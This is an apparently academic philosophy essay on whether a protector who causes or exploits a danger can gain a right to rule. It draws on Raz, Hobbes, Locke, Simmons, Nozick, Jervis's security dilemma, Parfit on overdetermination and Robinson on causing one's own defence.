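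Adam Tucker's *The Limits of Razian Authority* examines two earlier versions of the complaint that Raz's theory justifies too much. Tucker rejects Kenneth Einar Himma's charge that the theory doesn't limit what an authority may order, because Raz did describe such limits, if reluctantly. He finds Scott Hershovitz's charge more persuasive, that the normal justification thesis cannot rule out a rational and expert dictator. Hershovitz concluded in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the thesis is an inadequate test of political legitimacy. The poisoner is an expert dictator who also created the danger he is expert in handling. Anyone who thinks that expertise can't make even an innocent dictator legitimate will therefore reject his claim to authority regardless of who poisoned the water.

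### Whether the villagers owe him obedience

A defender of Raz could say that it is prudent for the villagers to follow the poisoner's directions, but that this gives him no right to rule. On this view, he is like an expert who knows which well is safe. Sensible people believe the expert, but he only gives advice, and nobody wrongs him by ignoring it.

Placani argues in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that meeting the normal justification thesis gives people reason only to act as if an authority were legitimate. The villagers have this kind of reason to behave each morning as if the poisoner were entitled to give orders, but it doesn't follow that he is.

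But the same is true of the geologist and of the strongman with his lookouts. If doing better by following someone's orders never gives that person a right to rule, then protection given now isn't enough to give anyone that right, and the defender has answered the poisoned-well case by giving up the theory's main claim. Raz could accept part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority says that his account gives people duties to obey without showing that they owe obedience to the state, or that the state has any fundamental right to rule. But Kirby points out that Raz later described the duties that commands create as "in some sense owed to the right-holder". And in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz said his problem included one person's standing to demand that another submit to his will. The poisoner seems to lack exactly that standing. Owens, in *What Is the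 Problem with Authority?*, accepts Raz's explanation of why someone might let another person decide for her, but maintains that a narrower problem about authority remains.

The comparison with advice also fails once the villagers have to coordinate. Suppose the safe well holds enough for everyone only if the north side draws in the morning and the south side in the evening, and the poisoner sets the times. A northerner who draws in the evening takes a southerner's water, so she has a duty to keep to the schedule even if she would have drawn up a different one. She isn't free to ignore it as she could ignore advice. But she owes this duty to the people waiting at the well, not to the poisoner. The villagers need him to tell them which well is safe, but they could choose anyone to draw up the schedule, and if they chose someone else, his schedule would bind no one.

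### Which reasons count

Raz's own conditions give the villagers some further protection, though the independence condition helps least. It excludes authority over decisions that are more important to make for oneself than to get right, and how to avoid poison isn't one of them. The condition would stop the poisoner from using his position to choose the villagers' religion or spouses, but it wouldn't rule out his authority over the water.

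For Raz, the villagers' reasons are facts about what is valuable, and they include moral reasons as well as reasons of self-interest. The villagers have reason to stay alive, but they also have reason not to strengthen a man who poisoned them, to discourage anyone who might copy him, and to find clean water elsewhere. Obeying him serves the first reason very well and the others badly. On a hot morning the reason to stay alive easily outweighs the others, and they should draw from the well he names. If he orders them to stop looking for a new spring, the balance is quite different, because obeying would keep them dependent on him. That order probably fails the dependence thesis too, because he gave it for his own benefit. He might try to disguise this by keeping them safe and comfortable, as the economist Mancur Olson's settled bandit does with the people he robs.

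So Raz's theory can take account of who caused the danger. The poisoning can give villagers a reason to resist, and sometimes a decisive one, but it is always one reason among others. The need for protection outweighs it more easily as the danger grows, so the poisoner's authority over the water is most secure when he has done the most harm.

Raz also held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could not rely on it to improve their decisions. The villagers might fairly doubt a man who has already tried to kill them. Kirby argues that Raz's writings support both sides on whether subjects must actually believe that the authority meets his conditions. Even if they must, this would only delay the poisoner's legitimacy. After a month in which nobody who obeyed him fell ill, the villagers would have good evidence that his directions about the water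 were reliable.

### The duty to stop poisoning

The most natural response is that if the poisoner is still adding poison, he owes it to the villagers to stop, and then they won't need his orders. If the damage is done but the pattern of the poison can be written down, he owes them the map. Like the strongman who set fire to the bakery, he can't charge for his help, and he can't demand obedience in exchange for the map.

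He also cannot complain if the villagers take the map from his house, because he ought to have given it to them. But while he refuses to hand it over, a parent with a thirsty child should still go to the well he names.

This response creates a problem for the theory because it relies on a judgment about the past. If the poisoner owes the map as a remedy for what he did, he is being treated differently from the geologist because of how the danger arose. One could reply that anybody who can easily save a village with a map should hand it over, guilty or innocent. That is plausible, and it means that even the geologist may not hoard her knowledge to stay in charge. But she could reasonably ask the village to pay for the months she spent surveying, while the poisoner couldn't, and it is hard to explain that difference without mentioning the poison.

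The case is hardest when he can't put things right by stopping. Suppose the poison is in the ground for good, no map is possible because the pattern keeps changing, and only he has the skill to follow it. He must then go on giving directions every morning, perhaps for the rest of his life, and the villagers must go on following them. His duty to repair the damage requires him to stay. It is fair to say that he directs the village, but he owes the villagers this work and can't claim their obedience as a reward. He must also teach his skill to anyone who can learn it, even though each pupil makes him less necessary.

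He might still tell the villagers not to dig new wells, saying that digging would spread the poison. If that is true, they shouldn't dig, because they would endanger one another. But only he can tell whether it is true, and he would lose the most if they found clean water.

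## The view that only free agreement gives a right to rule

The villagers never agreed to take orders from the poisoner. If only free agreement gives a right to rule, that is why he has no authority over them, and the innocent geologist has none over her village either until people there accept her. But it is hard to say which agreements are free. A shopkeeper who tells the strongman "I'll pay" and a patient who accepts an operation because she will die without it have both agreed to something.

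### Hobbes on submission from fear

In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes compared two ways people come under a sovereign. In a commonwealth by institution, people who fear one another agree to give someone power over them all. In a commonwealth by acquisition, they submit to a man because they fear him and he already has the power to kill them. Hobbes thought the two differed only in whom people feared. People act from fear in both cases, so if fear made agreements void, nobody in any state would be obliged to obey.

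Hobbes based authority on agreement, since he derived a conqueror's right from the submission of the defeated and not from the victory, but he counted as agreement what most people would call surrender. In his view, a king whom one nation chose and another submitted to may not demand more from the conquered nation than from the other, because his power over both is already absolute. Neither nation can accuse him of wronging it, since each has authorized whatever he does.

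One objection is that courts don't usually enforce promises made at knifepoint. Hobbes answered that such a promise fails when the law forbids what was promised, because the person had no right to promise it, and not because she was afraid. If the law allows it, she must keep her promise unless the sovereign releases her. A shopkeeper forced to promise a mugger 50 dollars therefore owes him the money until the law cancels the debt. Conquered people have nobody above the conqueror to release them, so their promise stands.

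### Locke and the robber

John Locke, writing a generation later, thought this was plainly wrong. In the chapter on conquest in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he describes a robber who breaks into a house, holds a dagger to the owner's throat and makes him seal deeds that sign over his estate. Locke held that an unjust conqueror gains no right to rule, just as the robber gains no title to the estate. Wearing a crown or leading more men changes nothing, except perhaps to make the crime worse. Locke added, much as Augustine had, that great robbers are honored only because nobody is strong enough to punish them.

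He also had an argument for why the promise fails. If someone takes my horse by force, it is still my horse, and he must give it back at once. Someone who forces a promise out of me must likewise give the promise back, which means releasing me from it. Since he can't rightly hold me to it for even a moment, I may treat it as void. Saying the words myself doesn't bind me, just as handing a thief my purse at gunpoint doesn't make it his.

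Locke noticed that anyone who defends a conqueror by saying that the conquered agreed admits that the conqueror needed their agreement. Hobbes accepted this, so the two disagree only about whether agreement from conquered people is enough to give a right to rule.

For Locke, even a conqueror who fights a just war gains very little power. He has power over the lives of those who took part in the unjust war against him, and he may take compensation from their goods. He gains no power over people who stayed out of the war, the children of those who fought, or his own allies. If the strongman justly defeats a gang that attacked the street, he may make the gang pay for the damage, but he gains no authority over the shopkeeper or the neighbour who fought beside him. This goes further than the argument that a protector gains no right from a danger he wrongfully created, because it means that even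 an innocent protector doesn't gain a right to rule by protecting people.

### Fear of the person one agrees with

A natural reply to Hobbes is that it matters whom people fear. According to notes from a seminar on Hobbes at Pomona College, one student saw a big difference between making an agreement with the person who is threatening you and making one with somebody else because of that person's threats. A patient who fears her disease and not her surgeon can give valid consent to an operation. Her consent would be worthless if the surgeon had threatened to kill her unless she signed.

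This doesn't quite answer Hobbes, though. In his commonwealth by institution, people make their agreement with one another, and they fear one another. The sovereign, whom nobody fears yet, is not a party to it. So in both cases people make agreements with those they fear, and Hobbes's parallel is closer than the student allowed.

The difference is better explained by whether one party threatened the other to get the promise. Suppose two neighbours, each afraid that the other will attack, agree to hand their knives to the baker. Each fears the person he is dealing with, but neither used a threat to get the other's promise, and both give up the same thing. The strongman threatens the shopkeeper to get her promise, and in return he only refrains from breaking her windows, which he already owed her. Locke's argument about the horse explains why the threat matters. The strongman must give back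 the promise because he took it by threat, while the neighbours took nothing that way and so have nothing to return.

Fear of a third party can also spoil an agreement. Suppose the surgeon secretly infected the patient and then offered to cure her for a large fee. She fears the disease, not him, yet he surely couldn't hold her to the fee. Whether an agreement binds therefore depends on whether the person who gains from it wrongfully caused the fear behind it. A direct threat is just the most common way of doing that.

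The strongman who secretly started the feud is in the surgeon's position if starting it was wrong. Telling the shopkeeper the truth would end the deception but would not make her free. A patient who learned what the surgeon had done would still buy the cure from him if nobody else sold it. Her agreement would mean much more if she could get the cure from another doctor and still chose the surgeon.

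Hobbes would reject this idea of wrongfully produced fear. He held that without a common power there is no law, and without law nothing is unjust. So before people have a sovereign, nobody can distinguish wrongful threats from rightful ones, and only the fear is left to consider. Locke believed that a law of nature binds everyone before any government exists, so a robber wrongs his victim even where there is no court. They disagree more about whether people have rights against one another without a state than about fear. Locke is much easier to believe on this point, because if Hobbes were right, armed men who rode into a lawless village and demanded half the harvest would do the villagers no injustice.

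### Running Hobbes's parallel backwards

Another student in the Pomona College seminar accepted that submission to a conqueror is like an agreement among frightened equals, but drew the opposite conclusion from Hobbes. Hobbes assumed that the agreement among equals is valid and inferred that submission is too. The student inferred that the agreement is void, on the assumption that submission to a conqueror is invalid. If this means no state can rest on consent, a state must rest on something else.

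The two inferences are equally good as logic. Hobbes can object to the student's inference only by saying that it would leave nobody with an obligation to obey, which he took to be absurd. Simmons, who thinks that most states lack a right to rule, wouldn't find it absurd. The conclusion wouldn't trouble Raz either, who gave consent only a marginal role.

Locke can block both inferences because he denies that the two agreements are alike. But his distinction helps only with people who agreed as equals, and Hobbes's founding assembly also contains people who didn't. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, excerpted in Pomona College's handout *Commonwealth by acquisition* (2013), the majority chooses the sovereign, and anyone who voted against him must accept him "or else justly be destroyed by the rest". Hobbes reasoned that the dissenter, by joining the assembly, had tacitly promised to accept the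 majority's decision.

Hobbes's argument is respectable when applied to people who chose to join. But he went on to say that someone who never joined must either submit or remain in a state of war, in which anybody may kill him without injustice. This person faces the majority much as a defeated man faces a conqueror, so what Hobbes called a commonwealth by institution, founded on agreement, is for him a commonwealth by acquisition, founded on force.

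The unwilling minority may not have troubled Hobbes. According to the seminar notes, most readers treat the peaceful agreement as his main account of the state, but the notes argue that conquest is the realistic one. On this reading, he described the peaceful agreement to show that even an ideal founding would produce an absolute ruler, so people living under conquerors shouldn't suppose that a better beginning would have made them freer. The minority is still a problem for anyone who thinks that only agreement makes rule rightful.

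### Why this protector and nobody else

Suppose the baker and half the street have freely hired the strongman, on good terms and knowing all about him. He now claims authority over the other half too, arguing that he guards the street very well and that decent people ought to support good protection.

Simmons is willing to suppose that everyone has a duty to promote justice and support just institutions, but he points out that this would be a duty to support all just institutions. It would give a person no more reason to pay taxes to her own just state than to help a needier just state abroad. So good service may justify having the strongman on the street, but neither good service nor Kant's duty to enter some civil society gives the shopkeeper a reason to choose him over an equally good firm two streets away.

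Simmons's argument implies that living on the strongman's street does not put her under his authority. He considers people in dangerous inner-city areas, or in remote places that their government largely ignores. Their state may be tolerably just on the whole, but it does nothing for them, and he thinks they owe it no more than foreigners do. Claiming the street as his territory doesn't help the strongman either, because Simmons thinks a state can have authority over land only if it already has authority over the people who live on it or use it.

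Simmons holds that a protector's past dealings with a particular person can single it out from other protectors. The clearest case is her consent, but he also mentions benefits she has received from it, as long as it hasn't violated her rights since. His position is therefore slightly broader than the claim that only agreement counts. Counting benefits doesn't help a protector that breaks her windows, because it has violated her rights. It may not help a well-behaved protector much either, given Simmons's doubts about unrequested benefits.

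He also thinks consent isn't always enough. It must be free and informed, and people can't bind themselves to an immoral arrangement. If half the street hired the strongman to keep provoking the gang, their consent wouldn't give the strongman a right to do it.

One objection is that protection may be impossible if people can opt out. Simmons answers that a protector may resist those who try to undermine it, but that declining to join doesn't undermine anything. If the arrangement would collapse without unwilling members, he thinks this shows that it has no right to save itself by force. Elsewhere in the article he says more cautiously that a person may stay out of an arrangement essential to other people's welfare provided that it can succeed without her. Both claims could be true, since she might have a duty to join that nobody may enforce. But Wellman's rescue case is a reason to think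 others may enforce such a duty, since Alice may take Carolyn's car without her agreement.

### Nozick on forbidding risky conduct

Robert Nozick tried to show how a protector could come to ban its rivals without their consent and without claiming any right that they lack. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a place with no government where most people buy protection from a single dominant firm. A few people, whom he called independents, prefer to catch and punish wrongdoers themselves. Some may do this badly, for example by consulting tea leaves to decide who is guilty.

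To decide whether the firm may stop her, Nozick considered other risky activities. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If his neighbours forbid him to drive, they gain some safety, but he loses a freedom that nearly everyone else has in a society built around cars. Nozick thought they may forbid it only if they compensate him for the disadvantage. Suppose running a car would have cost him 3,000 dollars a year and taxis will cost him 5,000. They owe him 2,000 dollars a year, since he would have spent the rest anyway.

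Nozick's principle is that people forbidden to do something that only might harm others must get compensation if the ban disadvantages them compared with the normal situation. A man forbidden to play Russian roulette on others is owed nothing. Neither is a factory owner whose neighbors forbid an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. These activities aren't a normal part of most people's lives, and the owner can make his product in another way. Nozick allowed that the owner might be due something if the dangerous process were the only way he could earn a living. He admitted that he hadn't fully worked out the principle and wasn't entirely comfortable using it.

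The woman with the tea leaves might punish an innocent person, so the firm may forbid her to use her method on its customers. It must then compensate her, because she has no defence against those customers if she can't threaten to punish them. Nozick thought the cheapest way to do this was for the firm to protect her against its own customers, at a reduced price if she can't afford the full one. The firm ends up protecting nearly everybody and suppressing every method of punishment it considers unreliable, which makes it very like a state.

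The firm claims no special right. According to Nozick, everyone may resist an unreliable system of justice and stop others from exercising that right wrongly, but only the strongest party can do so against everybody else. He called the result a de facto monopoly and acknowledged that the firm's unique position comes from its strength.

Libertarian anarchists, who think a competitive market would provide all rights-respecting protection, attacked Nozick's argument almost at once. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, collects their objections and sides with them. The economist Murray Rothbard objected that if people may use force against anything they fear is risky, there is hardly any limit to what they may do. Warren adds that Nozick's firm has a great deal of latitude, since it may suppress a method merely because too little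 is known about it.

Warren would let people use force against aggressive acts, such as a robber trying to break into a house, but not against everything that makes a violation of rights more likely. He concedes in a footnote that this rule wouldn't clearly allow force against drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. This is a serious concession, because most people think their neighbours may stop them from doing such things before anyone gets hurt, and Nozick's principle at least explains why.

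The objection about consent is harder to answer. Randy Barnett argued that compensating people doesn't make it permissible to violate their rights, because only they can waive those rights. Eric Mack told Warren that this begs the question, since Nozick claimed that forbidding a risk and paying for it violates no right. Mack seems correct. But Roy Childs also objected that the compensation offered is the state itself. The woman with the tea leaves objects to the firm's running her affairs, and the firm compensates her by offering to protect her. Nozick let her decline the offer, but the prohibition would still apply to her.

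### When the protector runs the same risk

Nozick mostly had in mind a firm whose methods are safer than those it suppresses. Suppose the shopkeeper's cousin patrols the street at night with a gun, and each year there is a one in a hundred chance that she will shoot a passer-by by mistake. The strongman's guards are better trained, and their chance is one in a thousand. If he forbids her patrols and compensates her for what she loses, he has a fair case under Nozick's principle. Nozick also held that people have a right to see evidence that a system of justice is reliable before anyone applies it to them, and that they may resist it until they have seen it. The same ought to hold for armed guards, so the strongman should have to prove his figures.

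Suppose the strongman's guards are exactly as dangerous as she is. His customers still have a right not to be shot by her, even though they hired somebody careless. So he may still stop her, just as a man who drives too fast may still take the keys from a drunk. If he does, the yearly chance of an accident on the street falls from about two in a hundred to about one in a hundred.

But she may stop him for the same reason, and with the same effect. His only rights are those his customers gave him, and she has just as good a right not to be shot. He patrols and she doesn't because he has more guards. Nozick's dominant firm could say in good faith that it was enforcing a standard that it met and others didn't. A strongman who knows he is no safer than the people he disarms can't say this. He still has the same permission as everybody else, but he can't justify being the only one who uses it.

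Nozick came closest to the problem when he discussed who may punish people for using unreliable methods. He said anyone may, provided they have reliably established the facts themselves. A strongman who reads tea leaves therefore may not punish a woman who does the same. This condition applies only to punishment, so he could still step in to protect someone she was about to hurt.

Another passage in Nozick counts more heavily against a claim of exclusive authority. Sometimes no single person's activity is dangerous enough to forbid, but everyone's combined activity is. Five groups might patrol the street when only two can do so safely. Nozick thought that the people at risk could forbid the combined activity, but he denied that anyone, including the dominant firm, has a right to choose which groups may continue. The firm has only the rights its customers had, and no customer had a right to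 make that choice. All five groups could agree to a lottery, perhaps with permits that they could sell to one another. But each would do better by staying out of the agreement and continuing to patrol while the others cut back. So a protector can't cite Nozick to support an announcement that there is room for only one armed group and that it will be his.

The compensation rule also works badly when the protector creates the danger. Nozick's firm compensates the independents by protecting them from its customers. If the cousin needed her gun against the strongman's own guards, he would be compensating her with a promise to make them behave, which he already owed her before he took the gun.

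### Democratic authorization

On Nozick's view, nobody is entitled to decide which two of the five groups may keep patrolling, so all five may continue, and sooner or later one of them will shoot someone. Many people would see this as a reason to think that a community must be able to make some decisions for all its members. Modern states usually grant that authority through elections.

Locke had already moved some way towards this. He said that a conquered people had lost a right to a legislature that the majority approved and freely accepted. In his view, nobody could suppose they had consented to their government until they had full liberty to choose it, or at least had laws to which they or their representatives had freely agreed. Someone who consents through a representative may never have agreed to anything in particular, and may have voted for a different candidate.

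According to Simmons, some contemporary philosophers admit this and look for a substitute. John Rawls wrote that nobody joins a society voluntarily, but that a just society comes as close to being voluntary as a society can. Thomas Nagel argued that political systems should try to realize some of the values of voluntary participation. Simmons finds this disingenuous. If these philosophers cared about choice, he says, they would want governments to offer several kinds of citizenship, help people who wish to emigrate, and make joining a more formal decision. He thinks they actually care about whether people ought to accept the arrangement. He also mentions a stricter liberal standard, described by Harry Brighouse, which requires both that people would reasonably accept a regime and that at least a majority freely consent to it.

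Majority consent is not everyone's consent. Nozick denied that individuals have any rights of the form "you may do this if 51 percent of the others agree", and inferred that a majority can't create such a right by voting. If the street's residents vote 60 to 40 for the strongman, the 40 haven't agreed to his rule. The best reply is that somebody has to decide which groups may patrol, and that giving everyone an equal vote is fairer than leaving the decision to whoever has the most guns. That seems right, and it gives the 40 a good reason to comply, but the reason is based on fairness rather than consent. It also applies only to matters that need a common decision, such as the number of armed patrols, and not to when the shopkeeper goes to bed.

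A vote also does less to give the winner a right to rule if the winner created the emergency in which people cast it. Suppose the strongman secretly provokes the gang and wins an election while its members are gathering at the bridge. The voters are in much the same position as the patient with the secretly infected wound, and Williams's critical theory principle suggests discounting their acceptance for a similar reason. A free press and a rival candidate would help, because reporters might find out about the feud and the rival might offer to deal with the gang. But if only the strongman can hold the gang off, even well-informed voters have little choice.

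The people on the street also can't vote away other people's rights. An election might give the strongman authority over those who took part in it, but it can't give him permission to endanger the families across the river, who have no vote and will suffer if the feud gets worse. Even the people who elected him to keep out burglars haven't authorized him to go looking for enemies.

Elections have one advantage over the promise Hobbes described, because voters can change their minds. A protector who may lose his job next year has a reason not to endanger the people who can dismiss him, though he may also be tempted to frighten them shortly before they vote. But this advantage depends on someone being able to replace him and make him leave. If the residents of a street vote to let him disarm everyone else, they can still vote him out the following spring, but they will have no way to force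 him to go.

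## Whether the protector causes the danger

Residents who want to vote out a strongman for bringing the gang to their street have to show that he did. He may answer that he was only defending himself, or that some other strongman would have started the feud if he hadn't. Governments often give the same answers, which are sometimes true. How much these answers help defend a protector's authority depends on what counts as causing a danger and on how causing one affects that authority.

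### Inventing, provoking, building, profiting and failing to stop

Tilly wrote that governments commonly "simulate, stimulate, or even fabricate" threats of foreign war. To simulate a threat is to invent it, as the strongman does if he reports burglars who don't exist. To stimulate one is to provoke it, for example by insulting the gang until it attacks. "Fabricate" could mean inventing a threat or building one, as the strongman would do if he gave the gang its first guns. Early modern rulers built threats at sea by commissioning privateers, private ships with permission to rob the enemy. Tilly notes that ships turned to piracy once the rulers no longer needed them.

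A protector may also profit from a danger he did nothing to cause, as a locksmith profits from burglary. Or he may fail to stop a danger he could have stopped, as when the strongman leaves the gate open at night. The three views of authority treat these cases differently.

| What the protector does | If making the danger forfeits the right to rule | If protection given now is enough | If only free agreement gives the right |
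| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invents the danger | Defeats his claim, since nobody needs him | Defeats his claim, since he protects nobody | Voids any agreement that rests on the lie |
| Provokes it | Defeats his claim if provoking it was wrong | No effect once the danger exists | Voids an agreement made from the resulting fear, if provoking it was wrong |
| Builds it | Defeats his claim if building it was wrong | No effect once the danger exists | Voids an agreement made from the resulting fear, if building it was wrong |
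| Profits from it | No effect | No effect | No effect, unless he hides it |
| Fails to stop it | Defeats his claim if he had a duty to stop it | Weakens his claim if he could stop it without coercing anyone | Voids an agreement made from the resulting fear, if he had a duty to stop it |

All three views disqualify only the protector who invents a danger. Most real cases involve exaggeration, which is harder to classify. If the gang has five members and the strongman says it has fifty, he may still have authority to close the shops on the few nights when they turn up.

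Provoking a danger differs from building one because someone else must choose to act on the provocation. The gang decides to attack and is responsible for doing so. People may also do many things that they know will attract wrongdoers. The shopkeeper, for example, may walk home past the gang even if she expects trouble. But *Provocateurs* (Ferzan 2021) discusses the legal philosopher Michael Moore's view that this freedom does not extend to exposing other people. In his example, nobody has a privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night for cigarettes. A ruler who taunts a neighbouring king is usually more like the person who sends the jogger than like the shopkeeper, because his subjects will bear most of the risk. He needs a good reason to impose it on them, such as sheltering refugees.

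### When protectors endanger one another

Suppose the strongman says he bought guns only because the gang might buy them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how states that all want peace can end up arming for the same reason. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, a problem called the security dilemma. Within a country, a person can put bars on her windows without threatening her neighbors. But Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

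When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but thought the British often overlooked that their own fleet could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel.

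He modelled the problem partly with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each may be tempted to leave and chase a rabbit. With two states, each ranks the outcomes as follows, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stays unarmed** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 4, B: 2 |
| **A arms** | A: 2, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

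Both states prefer the top left corner, but they can still end up in the bottom right. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 10, 7, 4 and 0 to each state, from best to worst, and A thinks B will arm with probability *p*. Staying unarmed is then worth 10(1 − *p*) to A, and arming is worth 7(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. Arming is better whenever *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. So A may arm even though it thinks B probably won't, and B may do the same.

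The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only unarmed state. If that outcome is worth 3 instead of 0, A will arm only if it thinks B is more than 75 percent likely to arm. Jervis argued the same point without numbers: a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. For a similar reason, some American analysts around 1960 thought that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union made its missiles harder to destroy.

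In a harsher version, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state most wants to be the only one with weapons. If they play only once, each will arm no matter what it expects the other to do. Such a state has something to gain by attacking, so it can't claim it armed only out of fear.

In the bottom right corner of the table, each government protects its subjects from weapons that the other government bought in response to its own. By Tilly's standard, both are to some extent running rackets, since their own actions partly cause the danger. But the forfeiture argument applies only to a danger that the protector created wrongfully, and a state that arms out of fear may have done nothing wrong. Tilly himself supplies part of the excuse when he says that before the twentieth century, any state that failed to put considerable effort into making war was likely to disappear.

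The excuse that a government was forced to compete is weaker if it didn't look for an alternative. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. As Jervis points out, it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

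Governments can also be at fault for not noticing that they frighten others. When the US Senate was considering the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. Jervis used this to show how a state that is sure of its own peaceful intentions can take another state's alarm as proof that the other state is aggressive. A protector who reasons this way will always think the danger is external, however much he contributes to it.

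### The plea that others would have done it anyway

The strongman's other answer is that the street would have been in danger anyway, because a rival was about to provoke the gang. Philosophers discuss this defense using cases of overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter individually made a difference to whether he died.

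Parfit accepted that neither man harmed him, in the sense of making him worse off than he would otherwise have been. But he thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why cases like this are awkward for consequentialists. Because they judge acts by their results, they seem unable to condemn an act that makes no difference, even when enough such acts together do great harm.

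Parfit's first solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. But the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, so Parfit needed a way to exclude bystanders. He counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which includes X and Y but not Astaire.

Parfit later abandoned this solution. In his draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that we should judge each man by what he had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because he made it more likely that the other would fire. If they made no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot, Parfit thought we would have to ask why they shot. But if there is even a slight chance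 that the other will hold back, each should hold back, since this can't make things worse and might save a life.

The later account is more useful for judging protectors because it covers what each of them knew and hoped to achieve. It also reveals a weakness in the plea when states use it to explain an arms race. One gunman might have fired whatever the other did, but in the Stag Hunt each state arms only because it fears that the other will. If A says that B would have armed anyway, and B says the same about A, they can both be wrong. The plea works only if the rival would have armed even without the pleader's own preparations, which may have persuaded the rival to arm.

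Even if a rival is certain to go ahead, that doesn't mean anyone has to go first. Jervis writes that Americans who opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb argued that their country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, which is a separate question from whether someone else would build the weapon.

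The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would take it if he refused. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover defended the view that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. But he warned that acts that seem to make no difference often have effects that people miss. Some of these effects spiral, as when a party loses voters because it already looks weak. A respected scientist's refusal might spiral in the same way by making the next candidate hesitate. Glover also raised the worry that people who accepted the no-difference argument would use bad versions of it to excuse terrible behaviour.

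Still, the plea isn't always a bad one. An outcome's being inevitable doesn't normally excuse the person who brought it about, but Levy, in *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable*, argues for an exception. Someone might be excused if he knows that another person stands ready to act in his place, and knows what that person would do. Many people seem to have a related intuition. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, found that people judge someone's responsibility partly by how easily another person could have replaced him.

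Suppose the strongman is right that a rival would have provoked the gang the next day, and that he knew this when he acted. Then the shopkeeper can't say she would have been safer if he had left the gang alone, and perhaps he owes her less for the harm. But it doesn't follow that he may tell her when to close her shop. If this excuse removed the obstacle to his authority, two strongmen who each provoked the gang could both avoid disqualification by citing the other, while one who acted alone could not. It would be very strange if a second person's wrongdoing made it easier to justify ruling the shopkeeper.

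The plea helps more if the protector can say that his rival would have done something worse. Some companies that build dangerous AI use it this way. Suppose the rival was going to arm the gang with rifles, and the strongman provoked the gang early, while it had only sticks. If he had no better way to protect the street, he may have done nothing wrong, in which case the forfeiture argument doesn't apply to him. But like the innocent geologist, he still needs some positive ground for claiming authority.

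### What evidence would settle causation

The evidence needed depends on what people accuse the protector of doing. To find out whether he invented the burglars, the residents need reports from someone he doesn't pay. To check whether he provoked the gang, they can see whether attacks become rarer in the months when he leaves it alone. If they suspect he created the danger, they should trace the guns and the money. His accounts may show that he earns more when attacks increase, but that establishes only a motive. If they accuse him of failing to stop the gang, they need to know whether he had the key, whether he knew the gate was open, and what he would have lost by shutting it.

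An arms race is harder to judge. Each side can usually point to something the other did earlier, and a state that arms from fear may buy the same weapons as one that plans to attack. The rival's response to reassurance is better evidence. A frightened rival should relax if it can inspect the other side's forces, while an aggressive one is likely to exploit any concession. But testing a rival this way can be disastrous if it turns out to be aggressive. Jervis notes that the British, partly because of their views about how the First World War began, assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was merely insecure, but it helped to destroy Europe. It is safer to begin with small exchanges, in which neither side loses much if the other cheats.

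A protector who says others would have created the danger should be able to name them. He should also show that they had the means, that their plans predated his, and that they would have continued if he had stopped. The last is the hardest to prove, and showing that they continued while he was racing them doesn't prove it. Private papers may help by showing which options officials considered, as the Seistan memorandum does. Since the protector usually holds these papers, it seems fair to count it against him if he refuses to release them after the emergency.

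### Robinson on causing the conditions of one's own defence

Even if the evidence shows that the strongman caused the danger, he may still have to deal with it. Criminal lawyers have studied a similar problem. Suppose the defective muffler on a man's camper starts a forest fire that threatens a town. He can save the town only by burning a farmer's field as a firebreak. Burning the field would normally be arson, but he can argue it prevented a greater harm. Should it matter that he started the fire?

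*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson 1985) surveys American law and finds that some states denied the necessity defence to anyone who had contributed to the emergency, even without fault. Similar rules applied to self-defence. Read literally, some of them would deny a man the right to defend himself against a neighbour who attacked him over the colour he had painted his house. Other states considered fault but treated someone who started a fire carelessly the same as someone who started it on purpose.

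Robinson proposed judging the two acts separately. Burning the field is justified because it saves the town, no matter who started the fire. The man must answer for starting the fire, and his liability for the field depends on what he intended or foresaw when he started it. If he started the fire so that he could lawfully burn an enemy's field, he is guilty of intentionally destroying the field, even if a stranger lights the firebreak.

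The main reason for the split is that the town needs someone to burn the field, and punishing the man for burning it would discourage him. If his act were unjustified, a farmer who cared more about his crop than about the townspeople could also lawfully stop him. And if a stranger helped him, the stranger would be acting lawfully while the man committed a crime, although both were doing the same thing. Robinson's rule also gives the man an extra reason to act. Because he created the danger, he has a duty to prevent it from doing harm, and he may be liable for the town as well if he lets it burn.

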